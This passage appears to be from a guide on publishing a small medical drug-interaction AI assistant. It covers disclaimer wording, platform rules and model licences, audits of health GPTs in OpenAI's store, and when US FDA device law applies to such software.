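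| Refusal | I can't help with that. | This demo does not answer questions about doses. A pharmacist can. If someone has taken too much, call emergency services now. |

The specific wording directs the visitor's doubt towards reassuring answers, the ones that can do serious harm, without weakening the warnings. Denecke and Gabarron also recommend warnings tied to the symptom and paired with an action, but they didn't test them against generic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues give some reason for pessimism, since their specific warnings changed people's opinions of the chatbot but not what they meant to do. The student could show each version to five of the ten people who try the demo and see whether they misread any of it.

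Writing the specific notice is useful even if visitors respond no better to it, because it can show that the headline is wrong for the page. "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together" can't stay above a notice against using the assistant for that. The student has to drop the headline or improve the assistant until the notice can be milder. Small print doesn't legally cancel a headline either, since regulators also consider a page's claims when deciding whether software is a medical device.

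If an error rate seems too alarming to print, that is a good reason not to open the demo to the public yet. The notice warns visitors that the assistant missed 24 dangerous combinations, but the next person who asks about one of them will still get the wrong answer.

### Names and professional titles

If the student calls the assistant "AI Pharmacist" and adds "Not a pharmacist" underneath, visitors have to decide which line to believe. The name has the advantage because it also appears in the link, in search results and in messages between friends, while the disclaimer appears only on the page.

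The evidence that titles raise trust is mixed. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the label made no significant difference for inaccurate ones. None of these labels described an AI with a professional title. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment in which advice from an "AI nurse" earned no more trust than advice from ChatGPT.

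The student has little reason to use a title, because it would either raise trust and so work against the disclaimer, or have no benefit. A name such as "Warfarin Interaction Search" describes what the demo does without contradicting the disclaimer.

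## Rules of hosting platforms and model licences

Calling a chatbot "AI Pharmacist" can also break the rules of the company whose model or site the publisher uses. Those rules vary a lot depending on how the publisher releases the chatbot. The student's hypothetical assistant, an open model on a free Hugging Face account, faces fewer checks than it would with almost any other release method.

### OpenAI

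OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit builders from claiming or implying that the AI has a professional qualification. This rules out the name "AI Pharmacist", and adding "Not a pharmacist" underneath probably wouldn't make it acceptable.

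The ban on tailored advice is harder to apply, because OpenAI defines neither "tailored" nor "appropriate involvement". "Do ibuprofen and warfarin interact?" asks for general information, while a question about which medicines a visitor's 78-year-old father can take with his tablets is much closer to a pharmacist's work. A pharmacist who approved every fixed answer in a warfarin-only assistant would have a good claim to be appropriately involved. Two pharmacists who read 100 test answers would have a weaker claim, and a pharmacy student has no licence.

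An earlier version covered any "provision" of such advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, so it arguably applied to people who asked ChatGPT about their own medication. The current wording is aimed at people who make tools for others.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), as between OpenAI and the builder of a custom GPT, the builder is solely responsible for the GPT's instructions and the output based on them. The builder's published claims about the GPT must be accurate and not misleading, which would be a problem for a claim like "92% accurate". OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although the document includes terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version sold to medical organisations.

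When OpenAI opened its store, it promised a mixture of human and automated review (*Introducing the GPT Store*). Its current help page, *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, mentions automatic checks before a GPT goes public. A builder whose GPT fails can change it and try again, keep it private, or in some cases appeal. *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* says the builder can't edit the GPT while an appeal is pending. Users can also report GPTs, and OpenAI can remove one at any time without notice.

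These checks do block some medical tools. In *GPT rejected for public sharing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a builder describes an assistant that helped eye doctors interpret two standard scores for eye injuries. OpenAI refused to let the builder share it because it "may provide tailored medical/health advice". The builder removed the mode for patients and parents, but OpenAI still refused, so a rule about licensed professionals blocked a tool meant only for them. The builder also pointed out that ordinary ChatGPT would do the same calculation, though a published tool with a medical name invites more trust than a private chat.

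Plugins, which are replacing custom GPTs, must also follow the usage policies, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* add further conditions. OpenAI doesn't accept trial or demo plugins. Descriptions may not contain unverifiable claims, and publishers must give users a support contact and a privacy policy. Plugins may not handle protected health information, a term from US privacy law that mostly covers records held by health providers and insurers. A list of medicines typed in by a visitor may fall outside that definition, but many countries treat it as sensitive. Where it is sensitive, the publisher may collect it only if the plugin strictly needs it, the user consents, and the plugin prominently discloses the collection. A drug interaction plugin would have to meet all these conditions before OpenAI considered whether its advice was tailored.

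These rules apply to the student's demo, which runs on an open model, only if an OpenAI model wrote the training data. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban also covers using its models to score or filter training examples. Whether a 3-billion-parameter drug assistant is a substitute for ChatGPT is debatable. OpenAI allows evaluation, so a student can use one of its models to grade the finished assistant but should be cautious about using the grades for further training. A student can avoid the question by using an open model whose licence has no such condition.

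### Hugging Face

Hugging Face deals with most problems after upload and does not check whether a medical model's answers are correct before its page goes live. Its content policy mainly covers illegal or abusive material, such as malware and non-consensual sexual images. Visitors can report a model or open a public discussion on its page, and staff can then ask for changes, restrict access or take the page down. Hugging Face expects publishers to write a model card and supplies a template, but they can upload weights without a card.

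Gated access is more useful to a careful publisher. The publisher can require people to log in, accept conditions and share their username and email address before they download the weights. Requests can be approved automatically or by hand. At 25 downloads a month, approving them by hand would take the student a few minutes a week. Gating also gives the student a list of people to write to if the model turns out to be dangerous. It doesn't restrict copies that others upload elsewhere or cover the demo's 300 monthly visitors, and the student would have to look after the email addresses.

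### Phone app stores

Apple and Google consider who the publisher is. Apple's App Review Guidelines have for years included a rule that apps offering services in highly regulated fields, including healthcare, should come from the organisation providing the service, not an individual developer. Drug dosage calculators must come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, insurer, pharmacy or similar body, or have a regulator's approval. Apple says it wants to be sure that someone will support the app in the long term. Many of the insulin calculators described earlier, which people had written for a relative, would not meet the rule on dosage calculators.

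Apple gives medical apps closer scrutiny, expects them to tell users to check with a doctor, and rejects those whose health measurements cannot be validated for accuracy. It now refuses apps that claim, as Instant Blood Pressure did, to measure blood pressure using only the phone's sensors.

Google requires publishers of medical apps on its Play store to register as an organisation, and asks every developer to declare whether an app has health features. If an app isn't a regulated device, the developer has to state this clearly in its description.

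The student probably could not publish the assistant under their own name in either app store. But people can still open the web demo in a phone's browser, without any app store review.

### Base-model licences

A licence comes with the weights, so it applies wherever the publisher puts the assistant. The licences on popular small models probably differ more than most hobbyists realise.

Google released the first MedGemma models in 2025 under its Health AI Developer Foundations terms. Developers may adapt and redistribute the models, but they must pass the restrictions on to anyone who receives the adapted model and obtain any authorisation the relevant health regulator requires before clinical use. Google describes the models as a starting point that developers must validate for their own purpose, and says that the raw output shouldn't directly inform diagnosis or treatment. For an individual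 publisher, the clinical-use clause mostly defers to the law. It adds little if the regulator requires nothing for a particular tool, but a publisher who lacks a required authorisation breaches both the law and the terms.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibits the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", and lists medicine among the examples. It also requires developers to tell users about the known dangers of their system. Because this requirement covers only known dangers, it gives developers an incentive not to test. A student who tests the assistant, finds 24 missed dangers and leaves them out of the model card breaks the policy, but would have had no known dangers to disclose without testing.

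Since Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama or its output has had to begin the model's name with "Llama". The rule is easy to follow, but a publisher who overlooks it breaches the licence as soon as the model is released.

Other models have licences that place no limits on medical use. Alibaba released most of its small Qwen models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows use for any purpose. However, licences can vary within a model family. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was licensed only for research and other non-commercial use, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions were under Apache 2.0. The publisher needs to read the licence for the exact model and for each new version.

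Licences are probably the weakest of these controls. Model makers rarely know what happens to their weights after download, and there seem to be no public cases of a maker enforcing a medical clause against a hobbyist. A publisher who dislikes the terms can also pick another model of similar quality. Licences still do some good, because a student who reads that MedGemma needs validation before clinical use learns that their own assistant needs it too.

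### What researchers found in OpenAI's store

Custom GPTs give the best evidence of how well platform rules work, since the store had both written rules and a review.

Researchers in Australia searched the GPT Store from 2 to 6 September 2024 and found 1,055 GPTs offering health information or help. More than half (587) dealt with psychology. They had hosted over 360,000 conversations, more than 80% of them with just ten GPTs. One called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)" had over 200,000.

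Of the 1,055 GPTs, 624 (59%) had a professional title in their name or description, most often therapist, psychologist or doctor. The share among all health GPTs is probably lower, because the researchers' search terms included titles such as "doctor", "nurse" and "therapist". None of the GPTs appeared in the American, European or Australian lists of approved medical devices. This doesn't show that any of them broke the law, because software that only provides information may not need approval.

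The researchers also questioned the ten most used GPTs about themselves. Two, both with "psychologist" in their names, declined to answer, and none of the other eight could cite research showing it was safe. The researchers did not test the quality of the GPTs' answers. They proposed that tools for the public use words like "information" instead of professional titles.

Ogundoyin and colleagues did test answers, on a much larger collection. Between 20 and 22 January 2026 they searched the store for 171 medical terms and found 9,245 GPTs, of which 6,233 remained after they removed 3,012 irrelevant ones. OpenAI's limit of about 100 prompts every three hours made it impractical to test them all, so they took the 1,000 with the most conversations, plus 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom.

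Each GPT received a diagnostic question from MedQA five times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for consistency with the question, accuracy, completeness, quality of citations and reasoning. Separately, Gemini read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions and scored how likely they were to break OpenAI's policies.

| | Top 1,000 | Middle 250 | Bottom 250 |
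|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score below 0.8 | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| Answer score of 0.9 or more | 70% | 78% | 68% |
| Description judged to break policy | 54.3% | 48.0% | 33.6% |

Ogundoyin and colleagues judged that 49.8% of the sample broke policy. The sample over-represents popular GPTs, which make up two thirds of it but about a sixth of the store. If the remaining 5,233 GPTs divide evenly between the middle and bottom groups, the rate for the whole store would be about 43%.

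Privacy was worse. Of the 170 GPTs that could send data to an outside service, only 73 had a privacy policy that the researchers could open. Another 62 listed no outside domain, and the other 35 had broken links, dead services or a link to a general website. Of the 38 policies whose text the researchers extracted, nearly 70% scored below the researchers' threshold, often because they left out data sharing or users' rights. OpenAI requires a valid privacy policy address for every such public connection. Links can break after publication, so checking them only when publishing isn't enough.

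### How far to trust the larger audit

The accuracy scores are the weakest part of this work. Each GPT apparently answered one clinical question, so the 7,500 answers are weak evidence of how the 1,500 GPTs handle medicine in general. The GPTs all ran on OpenAI's models, and much of the variation between them may come from the answer length and layout their builders asked for. A correct answer could also lose points for lacking citations.

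Five GPTs scored zero because they declined to give medical advice. They were arguably the ones that followed OpenAI's policy most closely.

Three other measures that Ogundoyin and colleagues used don't help much. Two compare the answer's wording with the question's, which is a poor test of whether the answer is right. The third estimates a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to each word, but ChatGPT's website doesn't show users those probabilities.

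The same problem affects the finding that popularity was almost unrelated to accuracy, because a noisy measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. In the simplest case, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1. If one question has a reliability of 0.1, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09. The researchers also calculated the correlation only among the 1,000 most popular GPTs, so it can't show whether those differ from the rest. It is still reasonable to ignore popularity when choosing a medical GPT, because nobody has shown that it predicts accuracy, though the audit doesn't rule out a link.

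The comparison with open models has similar limits. The ten open models averaged 0.456, about half the GPTs' score.

| Open model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 2022 | 120 | 0.648 |
| Aloe-Alpha | 2024 | 8 | 0.595 |
| Apollo | 2024 | 7 | 0.506 |
| Zhongjing | 2024 | 13 | 0.496 |
| MentalHealthChatbot | 2024 | 7 | 0.481 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 2023 | 7 | 0.472 |
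| JMLR | 2024 | 13 | 0.420 |
| BioMistral | 2024 | 7 | 0.387 |
| MedAlpaca | 2023 | 13 | 0.353 |
| ChatDoctor | 2023 | 7 | 0.200 |

The top scorer is far too large for a home computer, and small models have improved a lot since 2024. Apollo and MedAlpaca have identical results to four decimal places on the other three measures, which looks like a copying error. The table is decent evidence against building on a medical model from 2023, but weak evidence about current models.

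The policy scores are better, though they rate how builders advertise a GPT, not what it does. Ogundoyin and colleagues decided which scores counted as violations using k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups around their averages. They chose two groups, and the boundary fell at 0.45. The method would return two groups even if every GPT obeyed the rules or every one broke them, so the boundary alone doesn't show where violations begin. But the scores did form two distinct clumps, and experts who reviewed GPTs near the boundary mostly agreed with the split.

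People also checked a fifth of the policy verdicts and agreed with 89.5% to 92% of them. The reported kappa for this check is 0.95. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance and can't be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different set of labels.

The count of violations per GPT is probably inflated because the rules overlap. Most offending GPTs broke two or three of the four rules, but unlicensed medical advice counted as both a forbidden health consultation and an illicit activity, and personalised health advice without qualifications or a disclaimer also counted under the privacy rule. A single line such as "I diagnose your symptoms" could therefore break three rules.

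Even with these discounts, many GPTs that openly offered diagnosis got through OpenAI's review and stayed public, while the eye doctors' assistant did not. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps outside medicine. It tested 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's policies. Because one such answer was enough to count, the figure measures how many GPTs could break the policies, not how often they did. Most of the violations also occurred in the underlying GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, and customising them tended to make existing weaknesses worse.

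### Who should carry the duty

The uploader is the obvious candidate for a safety duty. The student decided, unprompted, to publish a drug assistant, chose its subject, training data and headline, and is the only person who knows that the 200 test questions came from the same labels as the training data. Google made a general-purpose tool and Hugging Face provides storage, but the student wrote the claim "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together". A duty on the uploader also leaves other people free to publish.

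Many uploaders can't or won't meet this duty. Some are anonymous. One author had published 690 of the 6,233 medical GPTs and is unlikely to have tested each one carefully. If the duty falls only on people who are hard to find and have no money to compensate patients for mistakes, it protects patients mainly when the uploader is conscientious.

Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot isn't their doctor. That is fair to expect of a pharmacist who wants a list of papers, but much less fair to expect of a visitor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one and has just read "Evidence-based drug interaction answers" at the top of the page.

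Makers of base models have money, specialists and reach. There are few of them, and one improvement to how a model handles overdoses or chest pain carries over to every assistant later built on it. The results from Rodriguez and colleagues support this argument for custom GPTs, where the builder can't alter the model. The argument is weaker for open weights, because fine-tuning can remove a maker's safety training, and the maker can't know that a stranger has turned a general model into a pharmacy assistant. If makers were responsible for every later use, they would probably stop releasing weights, and people who need a model that works offline would lose the most. It is more reasonable to expect makers to test emergencies and common drug dangers before release, publish the results, and warn developers about what fine-tuning can undo.

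Only hosts see all the assistants side by side. They can take one down in minutes, they profit from the traffic, and they already verify identities and scan for malware. Hugging Face could ask a publisher for the assistant's test set, which patients can't inspect. A host that lists thousands of medical assistants and never examines one is choosing not to know what it lists, whatever protection the law gives it.

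However, screening every medical upload would be expensive and would damage research. At the earlier rate of a minute and a half per answer, a clinician would need 12.5 hours to read 500 answers. Reviewing all 6,233 medical GPTs this way just once would occupy about 39 clinicians for a year, and builders could change a GPT the day after its review. A company the size of OpenAI could afford this more easily than a site that hosts millions of models for free.

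Researchers also need models that give harmful answers. Turner and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice so that others could study them, and a filter for dangerous answers would block these first. If Hugging Face had required the 0.8 score that Ogundoyin and colleagues use as their threshold for low accuracy, none of the ten open models they tested would have qualified, and nobody could have made the comparison. Screening would also be hardest on authors without institutional support and on models in languages that the reviewers don't read. Excluded authors could post their weights on a site with fewer rules.

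Checking the publisher takes less work than checking the answers, and the app stores have tried it. In March 2020 Apple announced that only recognised bodies should submit apps about COVID-19, meaning governments, health charities, companies with strong health credentials, and medical or educational institutions. Google set similar limits. CNBC reported that Apple had turned away independent developers, including one whose app showed case numbers from public sources.

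The stores introduced these limits within weeks, in an emergency, for one subject on which official information existed. As a permanent rule for all medical assistants, they would be a poor way to decide who may publish. The US National Eating Disorders Association, whose chatbot Tessa recommended calorie deficits to people at risk of eating disorders, would easily have qualified as a recognised body, while the volunteers who built OpenAPS would not. The most useful part of the precedent may be that Apple's list included educational institutions. If the student had to publish through the pharmacy school, someone with a reputation to protect would probably read the page first.

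Hosts could do most of the good with far less work by examining assistants once they have an audience. Some checks are quick enough to run on every upload, such as rejecting professional titles in names and testing whether privacy links work. The slower work of reading answers could wait until an assistant reaches 1,000 conversations. Only 358 of the medical GPTs had done so, and reading 500 answers from each would take a little over two person-years. Research models that few members of the public use would stay online without a review of their answers.

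At 300 conversations a month, the student's demo would come up for review in its fourth month. If it misses 8% of dangerous combinations, it would have misled about 13 visitors by then, so the student would still need to test it before anyone else tested it.

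## When United States law treats the assistant as a medical device

Hugging Face never asked the student whether the demo was a medical device. Under US law, that depends mainly on how the publisher intends people to use the software, and the student's headline is strong evidence of that intent.

### Intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software can meet this definition on any platform, including a website, according to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which the FDA still listed as final in September 2026. One of its examples is an app that switches on a light. The app is not a device if the maker offers it for general lighting,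 but the same code becomes one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

The FDA judges intent from outward evidence, such as labels, advertising, and what the maker says or writes. It also considers the circumstances of distribution, including whether the maker knows that people use the product for a purpose the label doesn't mention. The 2022 policy quotes an older wording of this rule. In 2021 the FDA added the product's design to the evidence it considers. It also clarified that a firm's authorised device doesn't gain a new intended use merely because the firm knows that health professionals use it in another way. That protection doesn't cover the student, because the assistant isn't authorised and most of its visitors aren't health professionals.

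The headline "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together" encourages patients to use the demo to avoid a harmful drug effect, which is close to the legal wording about preventing disease or other conditions. The line "For education only. Not medical advice." is also evidence, but it is weak because the headline encourages the opposite. It also doesn't help much that the student can't tell how many visitors ask about their own family's medicines, since the headline encourages those questions.

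A disclaimer matters more when it describes a real limit on the software. For example, the FDA does not treat software that shows medical images at staff meetings as a device if the software isn't meant for diagnosis and a permanent on-screen notice says so.

### The exemption for health professionals

Suppose the student drops the headline and rebuilds the assistant for pharmacists. In 2016, Congress excluded software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January.

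| Criterion | Would a version for pharmacists meet it? |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces | Yes, because users type drug names |
| Works from medical information, such as studies, guidelines and drug labels | Yes for retrieved text, doubtful for answers from the model's memory |
| Supports a health professional with recommendations | Yes, if the audience really is licensed professionals |
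| Lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently | Not without much better documentation |

The FDA expects the information to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", meaning sources that the medical or scientific community widely recognises and that evidence supports, such as peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks and government reference works. Drug labels and most PubMed abstracts fit this description, but the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model probably don't. When the search finds nothing and the model answers anyway, nobody can trace the answer to a source. The FDA says it would regulate software that bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. An assistant that declines to answer when its search fails is therefore in a better legal position than one that guesses, and it is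 also safer.

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program in which a professional enters several drug names and receives the known interactions. The student's assistant does nearly the same thing for a different audience. The FDA adds that such software should keep its information current and show the source prominently, such as by linking directly to DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's site for drug labels. The student's one-time download of 40,000 abstracts doesn't meet that standard.

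For this purpose, health professionals are people whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Labeling the page "for pharmacists only" isn't enough if the student knows that most visitors are patients, because known use is also evidence of intent.

The hardest criterion to meet is independent review. The FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the software was developed and tested. The output should also show what is missing or unknown about the patient. In one FDA example, software for following up mammograms is still a device even though the maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, partly because the maker gives no details showing that the development and test data were independent. The student's "92% accurate" claim also lacks those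 details.

In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression without providing the full studies or identifying the ones closest to the patient's case is also a device. A pharmacist arguably can't review the basis for the answer either if a fifth of the student's citations don't support it, so the citation checks described earlier may also affect the assistant's legal status.

At the town hall recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director at the agency, said that software built on a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. It is still unclear how an assistant that words its answers differently each time would show this. The FDA may ask for usability testing, but it has no specific recommendations on what testing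 would be enough.

Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption because a professional has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software didn't mention it. A question about a man on warfarin whose stools have turned black is urgent in this sense. The student should still keep the fixed emergency message, which is close to a list of emergency hotlines, something the FDA says is not a device.

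The January guidance also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single specific directive instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the criterion on supporting professionals, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Telling a pharmacist to avoid ibuprofen in a patient on warfarin would often qualify.

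### Recommendations to patients

Congress wrote the exemption for software that advises health professionals, so the FDA states in the January guidance that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". An assistant that tells the public whether to combine two medicines meets that definition, however good its sources are.

However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on much of this software. One example in its 2022 policy, which closely matches the student's demo, is software that gives patients or caregivers a report on drug interactions based on the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and current medicines. Another is a program where users enter an herb and a drug they want to take together and get a summary of the interactions reported in the literature.

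Under the same policy, however, the FDA does oversee software that analyses a patient's details and recommends a treatment to that patient. A chatbot can move within a sentence from information, such as "Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding", to a treatment recommendation, such as "Stop the ibuprofen and take paracetamol". The student can reduce the risk by having the program print fixed text, or by testing how often the model tells people to start, stop or replace a medicine. "Ask a pharmacist before taking any more ibuprofen" is probably safer, because the FDA also leaves unregulated some software that advises on when to consult a professional.

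| What the assistant does | For whom | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Searches labels and abstracts and shows the text | Anyone | Not a device |
| Reports known interactions between a visitor's medicines | Patients and relatives | May be a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| Tells a visitor which medicine to stop or take instead | Patients and relatives | A device that the FDA oversees |
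| Reports known interactions with current, linked sources and a full account of testing | Pharmacists | Not a device |
| Gives pharmacists the same answers without usable sources | Pharmacists | A device |
| Suggests meals or exercise for general health | Anyone | Not a device |

The second row gives publishers less protection than it appears to. The FDA calls this refusal to enforce "enforcement discretion" and justifies it by the low risk of such software. It published these examples before language models were common in consumer products. A program that looks up pairs of drugs in a checked database will rarely miss a listed danger. An assistant that fits the same description but misses 24 of 300 dangerous pairs is riskier, and the FDA could reasonably decide that the example doesn't cover it. The FDA can also change the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop an injured visitor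 from suing.

The FDA's separate policy on general wellness products, which it also revised in January 2026, won't help much either. It covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and checking drug combinations is not a lifestyle use. The revision mainly extended it to more wearable devices that measure things like blood pressure for wellness purposes.

The FDA doesn't regard software that makes dietary suggestions for general health as a medical device. That classification depends on the software's purpose, so a publisher can't infer from it that wrong answers would be harmless. The man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide, for example, had wanted dietary advice.

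### Who counts as the manufacturer

The FDA's definition of a manufacturer covers "any person or entity" and sets no minimum size. It includes anyone who designs, labels or modifies medical device software, assembles it from existing components, or gives users access to it through a website. A student who publishes an assistant is therefore its manufacturer if the assistant is a device.

If one person writes a software specification and hires a programmer to implement it, the FDA treats the first person as the manufacturer. By the same reasoning, a clinician who describes an app to an AI coding tool is responsible for the result. Someone who compresses the student's model and uploads it under a new name with the same medical claims may also become a manufacturer, since the definition covers people who modify or relabel a device.

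Several others are outside the definition:

- Companies that only distribute software, such as app stores, and companies that only host it. This probably covers Hugging Face.
- Providers of general tools for building software, which probably include the maker of a general base model.
- Licensed practitioners who build software solely for their own practice. The FDA gives the example of a doctor who makes a heart recorder for patients. Colleagues in the same group practice may use it as well, but a doctor who promotes it to other physicians generally becomes a manufacturer.
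- People who make software solely for research, teaching or analysis and don't put it into commercial distribution.

The student has no licence, so the practice exception doesn't apply. The research exception might apply, in which case it matters whether giving the assistant away counts as commercial distribution.

### Whether free weights count

The FDA's registration rules define commercial distribution as distributing a device that someone holds or offers for sale. If the student publishes only the weights, they can fairly argue that nothing is for sale. A file of parameters does nothing until someone runs it. The release would also look more like research if the model card describes it as a research model, makes no promises to patients and reports the test failures. Gated access would strengthen the case by giving the student some idea of who downloads the model.

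The argument is weaker than it first seems because courts have read "held for sale" broadly. In *United States v. Diapulse Corporation of America* (1975), a federal appeals court accepted that machines practitioners used to treat patients were held for sale, although the patients never bought one. Those practitioners presumably earned money from the treatment, unlike the student. But the law separately prohibits sending a misbranded device across state lines, whether or not it is sold.

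The public demo is much harder to defend as research. It is a finished product that invites patients to check their own medicines, so it isn't "solely for use in research, teaching, or analysis", as the FDA's exception requires. Linking to it from the model card would also weaken the case that the weights are research. A student who wanted to study the demo on real patients would face separate rules on investigational devices.

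No court seems to have decided whether free model weights are in commercial distribution, and there seems to be no public record of the FDA acting against someone who released a medical model this way. The closest precedent is probably the insulin software that patients built and gave away. The volunteers kept publishing it after the FDA's 2019 warning. But users had to assemble the software themselves, so the precedent is closer to releasing weights than to running a public demo.

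### What a device maker has to do

A manufacturer whose product the FDA oversees has to register each year and list its devices. The registration fee alone was more than $11,000 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and the demo earns nothing. Depending on the risk class, the manufacturer may also have to submit evidence before release. No existing class obviously fits a chatbot that answers questions about drug interactions, so the student might have to ask the FDA to create one.

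After release, the manufacturer still needs a quality system and has to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. If it corrects a device to reduce a health risk, it has to tell the FDA within ten working days. An individual can't realistically do all this for a hobby project, so the practical choice is to narrow the assistant until it fits an exemption or the enforcement policy, or to keep it private.

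The FDA also recommends quality systems even for software on which it doesn't enforce the rules. A student could follow the spirit of this by keeping a log of versions, test results and complaints.

Publishers who are unsure whether their assistant is a medical device can email the FDA's digital health staff. They can also pay a fee to formally request a classification, which the FDA usually answers with a confidential letter within 60 days. The request must include a description of the software and any proposed labelling, so it helps to write an honest headline first.

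### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions and was open for comment until 19 October. The FDA says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

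The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user's action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on this grid, while advice on adjusting insulin or on going to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

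This does not fit well with the FDA's existing policy. In 2022 the FDA said it would not enforce device rules on software that asks a user a set of questions about symptoms and recommends a type of health facility. Such software is close to the chest pain example, though a fixed questionnaire is easier to test than a chatbot.

Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive, and that software for patients may count as riskier because patients can't check the answer. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that starts with information can drift into instructions. The student's assistant would probably rank high on the grid whenever it tells a visitor what to take, because the result could be a serious bleed.

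The FDA's proposed testing is modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It would start with benchmarks in ten areas and continue with clinical confirmation, which could range from running the software on past cases to a prospective study. The test plan described earlier covers several of the ten areas, including dangerous combinations, emergencies, repeated questions and questions outside the scope, but leaves out deliberate attempts to trick the assistant, long conversations, and differences between users in dialect or literacy. The FDA also wants the people who grade open-ended answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and applies the same condition to a language model used as a grader.

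Testing would apply to "the final user-facing device", according to the paper as quoted by Innolitics. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that benchmark results for the base model alone are unlikely to be enough, because instructions, retrieval and the interface can all change performance. A student who starts from MedGemma therefore couldn't rely on Google's scores alone.

Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about training data, known failures and updates, which device makers could then cite. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that the device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). For an individual using open weights, a well-written public model card would be more useful than a confidential file.

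The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful, because the FDA has raised this idea for other devices but been reluctant to act on it. The monitoring is also a problem for a small publisher. One proposed method has independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, but the student's demo doesn't save any.

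The FDA's discussion paper does not settle whether a given assistant is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes this criticism and warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Lenz points out that a maker needs to set requirements before it can decide what counts as passing a test, but the FDA doesn't explain how to write requirements for software whose outputs vary.

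In September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. However, in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that Innolitics describes as enabled by a language model. The two descriptions probably rely on different definitions, since Innolitics says that the product holds a conversation with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath. The warfarin-only assistant with pharmacist-approved answers would have a similar design.

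### Specialised assistants and general chatbots

Under the rules above, it can be argued that health chatbots are already devices. The definition covers software intended for treating or preventing disease, the exemption covers only software that advises professionals, and the FDA says that recommendations to patients meet the definition. A company that advertises health features, and knows that millions of people use them to decide about treatment, would find it hard to deny that its chatbot is intended for medical use. On this view, the FDA could act under existing law if it chose to. Some experts want it to act. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

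A company with a general chatbot can argue that it sells a general tool. The FDA doesn't treat a phone maker as a device manufacturer merely because its phones can run medical apps. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. That describes the agency's practice accurately, but nobody has tested in court whether the law requires it.

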